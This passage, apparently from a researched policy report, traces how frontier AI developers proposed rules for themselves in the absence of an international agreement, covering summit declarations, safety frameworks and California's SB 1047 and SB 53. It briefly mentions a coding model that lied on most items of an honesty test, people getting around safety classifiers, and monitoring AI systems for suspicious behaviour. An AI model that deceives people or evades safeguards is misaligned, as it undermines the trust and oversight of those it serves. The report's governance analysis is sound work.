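# AI developers' proposals for their own regulation in the absence of an international agreement

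## The missing international agreement and the rules companies offer instead

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of companies train them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and as of December 2026 no international agreement binds these developers. National and regional laws regulate them in part. The European Union's 2024 AI Act applies to models that companies place on the European market, and several US states have passed frontier AI laws since 2025. Since 2023, the developers have also put forward rules of their own, often ahead of these laws. These include policies for their own conduct and designs for a US law, an industry-run standards body, or oversight across borders.

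### What exists internationally

The nearest thing to a treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in Vilnius on September 5, 2024. Twenty states and the EU have signed, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. Signing alone does not oblige a state to carry out the convention's terms. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it (Council of Europe, 2024). In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed one ratification, the EU's, from May 15 of that year. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needed four more ratifications, including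 three from members. Because of the waiting period, it cannot take effect before February 2027.

Even in force, the convention would change little for a frontier developer, because its duties fall on governments. Each party must apply the convention's principles to its own public authorities. For private companies, a party may either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU declared that it would meet the obligation through its existing AI Act. Article 3 excludes national defence and lets governments exclude national security. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of what a frontier developer does before a release would fall under that exemption. Enforcement is also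 light. Governments report periodically to a conference of the parties and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose.

The declarations from the international AI summits have far more signatories but no legal force. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a statement about the risks of frontier AI. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a set of promises called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that the United States did not join the Paris statement in 2025 but endorsed the New Delhi one in February 2026. The official New Delhi text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), lists 90 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Fortune's *India's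 AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 endorsers when the text first appeared and described the week as "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment.

The New Delhi text, the most widely endorsed of the summit texts, leaves security partly to the companies. Its signatories recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks", but they impose no duty on developers.

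The United Nations has two bodies on AI, and neither can make rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the technology and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss its governance. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that the resolution passed by consensus. Six months later, the United States demanded a recorded vote on appointing the panel's members. The appointments passed by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

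The dialogue first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. The outcome was a co-chairs' summary of themes and areas of convergence, as CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reported. The panel presented its first report at the same meeting. The panel's co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they said these would politicise its evidence. A second session will follow in New York in May 2027, and the dialogue has no mandate yet for a third. Other efforts from 2026, such as the G7 leaders' lunch with AI executives at Évian in June and the "Manchester Compact" that Britain proposed in November, have not produced binding rules either.

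### Why governments have not agreed

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the governments gathered in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that AI governance must be local because it has to fit the needs of particular people, and that a focus on speculative risks protects incumbents and holds back developing countries. He objected to international control but not to every rule, and in the same speech he backed a national policy framework for the United States.

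The US refusal matters a great deal because most frontier developers are American, but it does not fully explain the lack of an international agreement. Nineteen other states have signed the Council of Europe convention, and a few of them could bring it into force without the United States by ratifying it, but none had done so by October 2026.

Rivalry with China is the second common explanation. The American delegate gave a version of it when urging the UN not to regulate technologies "that will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed an agreement to establish in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed discussion among policy specialists that month. The unnamed participants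 saw distrust between the two countries as a constraint on cooperation, and some described the new organisation as an exercise in optics, with no Western members.

The positions of the United States and China matter so much because of their share of the world's AI computing power. According to the UN panel's report, the United States holds roughly 75% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China roughly 15%. If either country stayed out, an agreement would exclude most of that capacity or the main competitor, and each government can cite the other's absence as a reason to stay away. Both have signed the same documents when these imposed no obligations, as at Bletchley and New Delhi.

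Many governments also want capacity-building, meaning help with acquiring and using AI. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN collected before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first.

The speed of the technology partly explains the lack of an international rule, but governments' disagreement about whether they want one explains more. The UN panel warned that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. It estimated that the length of software task an AI agent can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would have grown between roughly tenfold and sixtyfold in the two years after the Council of Europe convention opened for signature, during which the convention gained one ratification. This speed makes any rule harder to write well and slow procedures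 more harmful. But the EU, California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier AI laws while the technology was moving at the same pace.

In July 2026, Beier and MacCarthy wrote in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* that international agreements "seem years away" and concluded that the US Congress should act first. The companies' proposals are largely meant for the period before such agreements exist.

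### What a rule has to settle

Drafters of rules for frontier developers must first decide whom the rules cover. Most have used a compute threshold, which applies a rule once a model's training has taken more than a set number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. This is the total number of operations, not a chip's speed in operations per second. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and US state bills have often followed it.

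A leading AI chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. Ten thousand of them at full speed would perform 10^25 operations in about 12 days and 10^26 in a little under four months. Real training runs take longer because chips seldom run at full speed.

The main advantage of a computing-power threshold is that a developer can estimate the training total before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. Beier and MacCarthy object that such thresholds are arbitrary because they measure computing power rather than actual risk. Legislators also use other criteria. The EU can designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous, and some US bills add a test of revenue or training cost, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank.

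Anyone drafting a federal AI law in the United States must also decide how far it should preempt, or displace, state laws on the same subject. The Trump administration wants a light national framework that would preempt existing and future state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on such laws but dropped it. Beier and MacCarthy favour much narrower preemption, in which federal law alone would govern biological weapons and cybersecurity, and states would keep their consumer protection, privacy and liability laws. Preemption would give companies one set of obligations instead of many, but whether it benefits the public depends on how the federal rule compares with the state rules it replaces.

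An audit, meaning an examination by an outsider, can be procedural or substantive. If a developer has promised to test each model for help with biological weapons before release, a procedural auditor confirms that the company ran the test and followed its own stated process. A substantive auditor judges whether the model or its safeguards meet a set safety standard, so a company could follow its process exactly and still fail. Legislators have not settled on either kind. Illinois requires outside audits, while California asks developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. According to CSIS, a requirement for third-party checks was added to bills in both California and New York but was removed before the governors signed them.

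The options for writing and enforcing rules range from self-regulation to statute. Under self-regulation, companies write their own rules and enforce them on themselves, without state power behind them. Under supervised self-regulation, an industry-funded body writes and enforces the rules, and a government agency oversees that body and can overrule it. Under statute, a legislature passes the rules and public authorities enforce them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, remains close to self-regulation despite the government's part in it.

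The scale measures who holds the power and is a poor guide to how strict a rule is. A statute may require only that a company publish its own safety policy and follow it, while a voluntary promise may be strict as written.

### Four kinds of proposal

A developer can propose rules for itself, a national law, an industry body or an international scheme. An example of each:

- **Rules for itself.** In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, leading AI companies, 20 of them by CSIS's count, promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.
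- **A national law.** Anthropic has proposed a US agency with release-blocking power, that is, legal authority to stop a model's release if the model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm.
- **An industry body.** Google proposed a new body for frontier AI, known as FARO, which the industry would fund and the federal government would supervise.
- **An international scheme.** Anthropic has also called for worldwide coordination around a standards body that could slow or pause the release of models.

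The last three examples come from *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), which compares five companies' positions. The categories overlap, since Google's organisation would need a federal supervisor and therefore some federal action. Pielemeier and colleagues found that the companies disagree most sharply about whether anyone should slow frontier development at all. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects review before release and has argued that even a month's delay could make the United States lose its lead. He proposes instead that companies give the government technical staff and partly trained models while training is still under way.

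All of these plans raise the questions of whether they can substitute for public rules and whether they shape the public rules that follow. The first depends on whether a company keeps to its plan when doing so is expensive, whether outsiders can tell, and what happens if the company rewrites it. On the second, CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic, and found that the most demanding state bills failed while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Lobbying could explain that pattern, but so could legislators' preference for requirements that companies have already shown they can meet. CSIS describes a "coevolution" in which governments and companies influence each other.

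## 2023 to 2025: voluntary commitments and company safety frameworks

In 2023 the leading AI companies began by asking for government licensing. On May 16, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability. The agency would set safety standards and could withdraw the licence of a company that broke them. Independent experts would audit models against the standards. A week later OpenAI suggested that superintelligence might eventually need an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy.

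Microsoft published a more detailed plan, *Governing AI*, on May 25. The company proposed licensing both the developers of highly capable models and the data centres that run them. It also proposed requiring "safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids and water supplies. The government would decide which systems count as high-risk. Operators would have to build in a way for people to slow or stop those systems, and test it regularly. The systems could run only in licensed data centres, which would provide a second brake if the first one failed.

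A licensing system requires a company to satisfy a regulator before it acts. Congress did not pass a licensing law. The next step came two months later and did not require legislation.

### The White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*. Eight more companies signed in September, including IBM and Nvidia, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list eight commitments:

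1. **Testing.** Companies would have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find flaws, a practice known as red-teaming. The tests would cover weapons, hacking, autonomous behaviour and harm to society.
2. **Sharing information.** They would tell other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
3. **Securing model weights.** Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Companies would guard unreleased weights against hackers and insiders.
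4. **Outside reports of flaws.** They would offer rewards to people who find vulnerabilities.
5. **Marking AI content.** They would develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-made audio and images.
6. **Public reporting.** They would publish what their models can and cannot do, suitable and unsuitable uses, and the results of safety tests.
7. **Research on social risks.** This covered bias, privacy and the protection of children, among other things.
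8. **Work on society's greatest challenges.** Companies would support projects on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help students and workers to benefit from AI.

None of the eight commitments specifies a test result that should stop a release. The first version applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which excluded every model then on sale, including GPT-4. In September the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model. Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* notes that the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but not the commitments.

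Also in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association for frontier AI safety. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum gives its members a channel for sharing information about risks, and it helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. It also publishes technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice. Wang and colleagues describe these reports as partly intended to help companies comply with voluntary commitments. The reports are guidance, and members face no legal penalty for ignoring them.

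### Scoring the signatories

The White House set up no system to check whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues tried to check from the outside by breaking the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and applying them to all 16 signatories. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met it. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

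The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic at 80.0% and Google at 76.7%. Apple, which had signed last, scored lowest, at 13.3%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

Companies scored lowest on the commitment to secure model weights. The paper's abstract gives the average score as 17%, while the results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure must be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none met more than two of the three indicators, so the average could not have exceeded 20.8%.

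A zero on this measure means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have good security that it prefers not to describe. The signatories never promised to publish proof, except under the sixth commitment, on public reporting. The researchers accept that full openness about security could weaken it, but argue that at least one company met each indicator on model weights, so the others could probably disclose more than they do.

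High scores need similar caution. Fourteen companies received full scores for marking AI content, but many had nothing to mark because they made no audio or image models. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

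Frontier Model Forum members averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Membership itself helped companies earn one indicator, on sharing information about risks, but that indicator accounts for at most 3.3 points of the nearly 34-point gap. The Forum's members are also among the largest and best-known developers, with more staff to write reports and more reason to publish them. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of membership from that of size, or show that the pledges changed what any company did. For example, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they might have done anyway to advertise them.

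### How a safety framework works

A safety framework names in advance the capabilities that should trigger action, which the White House text did not do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its own *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework.

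Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8 and is in force as of December 2026. A model crosses the policy's first capability threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

Anthropic then has to find out whether a model has that ability, which has proved harder than the company expected. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not establish that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such studies finish. Anthropic (2026) calls this the "zone of ambiguity" and says it has applied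 the safeguards as a precaution in such cases.

Anthropic first activated the safeguards for this threshold, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), in May 2025. Separate AI models called classifiers scan users' questions and the model's answers, and block dangerous material. Trusted users, such as vetted researchers, can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers and works to prevent theft of the model's weights. Under the current policy, it must keep these protections or replace them with others at least as robust.

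The release decision used to follow directly from the first three steps. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025), the company could release a model if the model was far enough below the next threshold, or if it had crossed the threshold and the required safeguards were in place. If Anthropic could not implement the safeguards at once, it had to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" until it could.

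Now the decision rests more on overall judgement. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a risk report that describes the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks their benefits justify those dangers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the report is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group without a financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors. The board and the trust must both approve the report, but only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

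About once a year, an outside firm carries out an audit that, under the policy, focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The policy requires a more thorough outside review of the risk report if a model crosses a different threshold, on automated research, and Anthropic has also removed so much from the public version of the report that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The trust can also request a review at any time.

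Anthropic can change all of these rules without anyone else's consent. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reproduces a clause introduced in October 2024, when the procedure was the same. At that time Anthropic promised to publish any new version before it took effect, but it may now publish on the day the version takes effect.

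### Seoul spreads the format

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and later signatories brought the number to 20. They had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. Each framework was to define the thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. The companies also committed not to develop or release a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below those thresholds.

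On paper, the Seoul commitments went well beyond the White House ones because they included a promise to stop. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own compliance, and there were no penalties. When version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was current, METR counted twelve developers with a published framework, so by its count at least eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had none.

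xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how little a precise threshold can achieve without a referee. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes its record for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to company safety policies. xAI published a draft consisting largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version in August, six months late. The August version barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

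### Anthropic drops its general promise to stop

Anthropic had adjusted its policy several times before the large rewrite of 2026. In 2024 it reported four cases in which it had not met the letter of its own rules. For example, it finished one set of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of others. It judged that these lapses posed minimal safety risk, and the next version of the policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

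In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. In May, the month it first applied ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that this threat mattered little because the danger at that level came mainly from large numbers of people getting around the safeguards, and few employees would be able to steal a model.

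The rewrite of February 2026, version 3.0, altered the basic design. The table compares the older rules with those in force in December 2026.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | A "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" | A promise to delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
| Standard for more capable models | Required safeguards for each safety level, with level 4 and above largely undefined | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained, recommended to the whole industry |
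| Anthropic's own plans | Safeguards as conditions for training and release | Protections it will maintain, and a roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Outside scrutiny | Expert input on Anthropic's assessments | Published outside review of the risk report, compulsory in some cases |

Anthropic now writes of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two narrow scenarios. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then hold back until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it will wait until its own protections are at least as good.

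Neither scenario covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. The companies are most likely to face this situation, and Anthropic cites it as the reason for the change. The policy does not commit Anthropic to stopping in such a race, though the company says it "would strongly consider" doing so.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests often cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold, which weakens the case for asking others to act. Second, the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. Third, one company may be unable to provide some of the safeguards for later levels on its own. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

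These rest on an argument about collective action. If the careful companies pause while the others continue, the least careful will determine how fast AI develops, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do frontier safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened and that it was preparing for the possibility. The argument is convincing for security that no private company can build, but less so for release decisions, because a company can always withhold its own model if it accepts the commercial cost.

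Another defence is that a company can be more honest about its test results if a positive one doesn't halt its business. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result, but the threat of a halt gives the people running a test a reason to hope for a negative result. Having someone outside the company run the tests would also ease that pressure, without removing the threat.

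Anthropic's earlier promise was less firm than many readers thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company will not follow. GovAI values the new risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

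### The first threshold under the new rules

Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic reached a threshold for the automation of AI research, which could speed up every other danger. The older policy had treated this threshold as a reason for stricter safeguards. A company meets it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace and the automation of research is a plausible cause.

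Doubling here means two years' worth of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods each year, which multiplies the effective scale of training by nine. Two such years would multiply it by 81, so a company would meet the threshold if it achieved roughly an 81-fold increase in one year.

Anthropic redefined this threshold on July 8, 2026. Under the new wording, a large speedup in research from AI tools would not count if other factors slowed research enough to keep overall progress level, because Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. The company's next risk report described its models as of July 15, 2026, and put the acceleration at less than a factor of two.

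METR examined a private version of that report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that it had done so.

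On November 10, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not attribute the finding to any current model. Zinner points out that the public cannot check this forecast because Anthropic has not said which models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

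The policy ties several company plans to this threshold. Anthropic will keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It will run ambitious security research projects and test its models systematically for harmful tendencies. It also planned to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. These goals are not binding, but Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached the roadmap version of the last one, for chemical and biological weapons, in October 2026, almost three months early.

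Meeting the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. The company nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In an essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), described the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral. The pause is good evidence that a frontier developer can hold back while its rivals continue, but Anthropic alone decides when it ends.

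### How OpenAI and Google treated their own frameworks

Before Anthropic rewrote its framework, OpenAI and Google had already made theirs depend partly on what competitors did. In February 2025 Google DeepMind added that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. In the April 2025 replacement, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It undertook to announce any such adjustment and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Both companies reasoned, much as Anthropic did, that one company's restraint protects the public less when others do not share it.

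The more specific complaints are about how the two companies applied their rules in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Gallagher says that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but later in the report it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

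OpenAI defended itself by saying the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant the misalignment safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. No outside body was responsible for settling the question before the release.

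The complaint against Google depends on the order of events. On February 12, the company released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and this increase appears to qualify.

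A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety tests, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. If this is right, Google cited the wrong model's evaluation for seven days. The clearer failing is that the public could not see the further tests Google says it ran at the time.

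### Checking the critics' account

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, uses this history to argue for federal standards. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all retreated from their own safety promises or found ways around them in the past two years. ARI gives no examples there, so the claim has to be checked against each company's record.

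It holds for Anthropic, whose own documents show both the old commitment and its removal. For OpenAI, the April 2025 clause loosened the framework in writing, but the charge over GPT-5.3-Codex depends on the interpretation of a disputed passage. The evidence is weakest for Google. Its 2025 clause made its protocols less certain, but the Deep Think case depends on an inference about which model was running.

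Outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, reached a similar verdict in July 2026. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, and described this as "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Axios noted that the panel included several people with strong concerns about advanced AI. The panel ranked Anthropic first of nine companies, with a C+, even though Anthropic had made the most conspicuous retreat.

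ARI adds that no external standard prevented these changes. That remains largely correct even where state laws such as California's SB 53 require a company to follow its published framework, because the company still writes that framework. In its August 2026 proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI complains that developers can revise their safety commitments "at will". Anthropic needs its board's approval and must publish each new version, but nobody outside the company can block a change.

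Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy, five of them in 2026. Some revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

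## 2024 to 2026: how company frameworks entered state and European law

Until 2025, no US state law penalized an AI developer for breaking its own safety framework. California, New York and Illinois now require the largest developers to publish one, and companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice agree to do the same. These requirements resemble the frameworks that companies had been writing for themselves since 2023. The drafting histories of the state laws and the Code are the best available evidence on whether developers' rules shape public regulation.

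### What would show influence

A resemblance between a law and a company document proves little by itself, because both may draw on the same experts. The case for company influence is stronger if:

- a company published the same idea first;
- legislators cited the company's document or practice;
- legislators dropped a clause after companies objected to it;
- nothing else, such as expert advice, campaign groups or the threat of a veto, explains the result equally well.

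The most useful clauses for judging companies' influence are those on which companies and other advisers disagreed. When everyone wanted the same thing, readers cannot tell from the final text whose opinion counted. Companies may also have more success keeping provisions out of a law than getting them in, so each kind of influence needs separate evidence.

### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the whole system down before they could train a model. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An outside auditor would have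 checked their compliance, and operators of large computing clusters would have had to assess whether customers planned to train a covered model.

The protocols the bill required resembled those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) pointed out. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, before the bill. Some of the bill's harsher parts also resembled earlier company proposals. Altman had asked the US Senate for independent audits in May 2023, and Microsoft had proposed emergency brakes for AI systems that control critical infrastructure. Much of the industry nonetheless opposed the bill in 2024.

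In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted to keep what it called the safety core and remove or change clauses it considered burdensome. One of these was "broad pre-harm enforcement", which let the state enforce fixed standards for companies' protocols before any harm occurred.

Wiener amended the bill in mid-August. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the new version eliminated the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office for overseeing developers, and no longer named full shutdown or deletion as remedies a court could order. TechRepublic reported in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* that a smaller Board of Frontier Models would replace the division and that developers would no longer submit safety information under threat of perjury.

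The legal standard also changed. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks, whereas the earlier text had required "reasonable assurance". According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill*, the change probably made the safety requirement less rigorous but made the law more predictable, because courts have applied the reasonable care standard for hundreds of years.

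Wiener and Anthropic both acknowledged the company's influence on the bill. According to Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, Wiener said, "We accepted a number of very reasonable amendments proposed", and thought he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but was not certain.

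This episode ties a named company to changes in a text more directly than any other in these five histories, but Anthropic was not the only critic. A letter to the speaker of the California Assembly, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), shows that its signatories had raised serious concerns with Newsom on August 15 and still saw substantial problems after the amendments.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it was not based on enough evidence about how AI was developing. He then asked a group of experts to study the question.

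### SB 53 and the changes of September 2025

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. Wiener's office amended his new bill, SB 53, to "more closely align" with the report, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025.

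SB 53 requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights. The law does not set the thresholds or the required strength of the safeguards. Before or when it releases each new frontier model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

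In the findings of *SB 53* (2025), California's legislature acknowledged that the major developers, without any law requiring it, had made writing, following and publishing such frameworks a best practice in their industry. It added that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The law requires each framework to explain how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". A developer may publish the required model information in a system card, the safety report that companies already issued with their models.

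Anthropic (2025), the first large AI company to endorse the bill, said it would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. For those developers, the main change was that these practices became legally binding. Lawfare noted that the law also requires disclosure from companies that had not followed them, such as xAI.

Before the Assembly voted, Wiener narrowed the bill. The Assembly committee listed the changes under the heading of addressing "opposition concerns".

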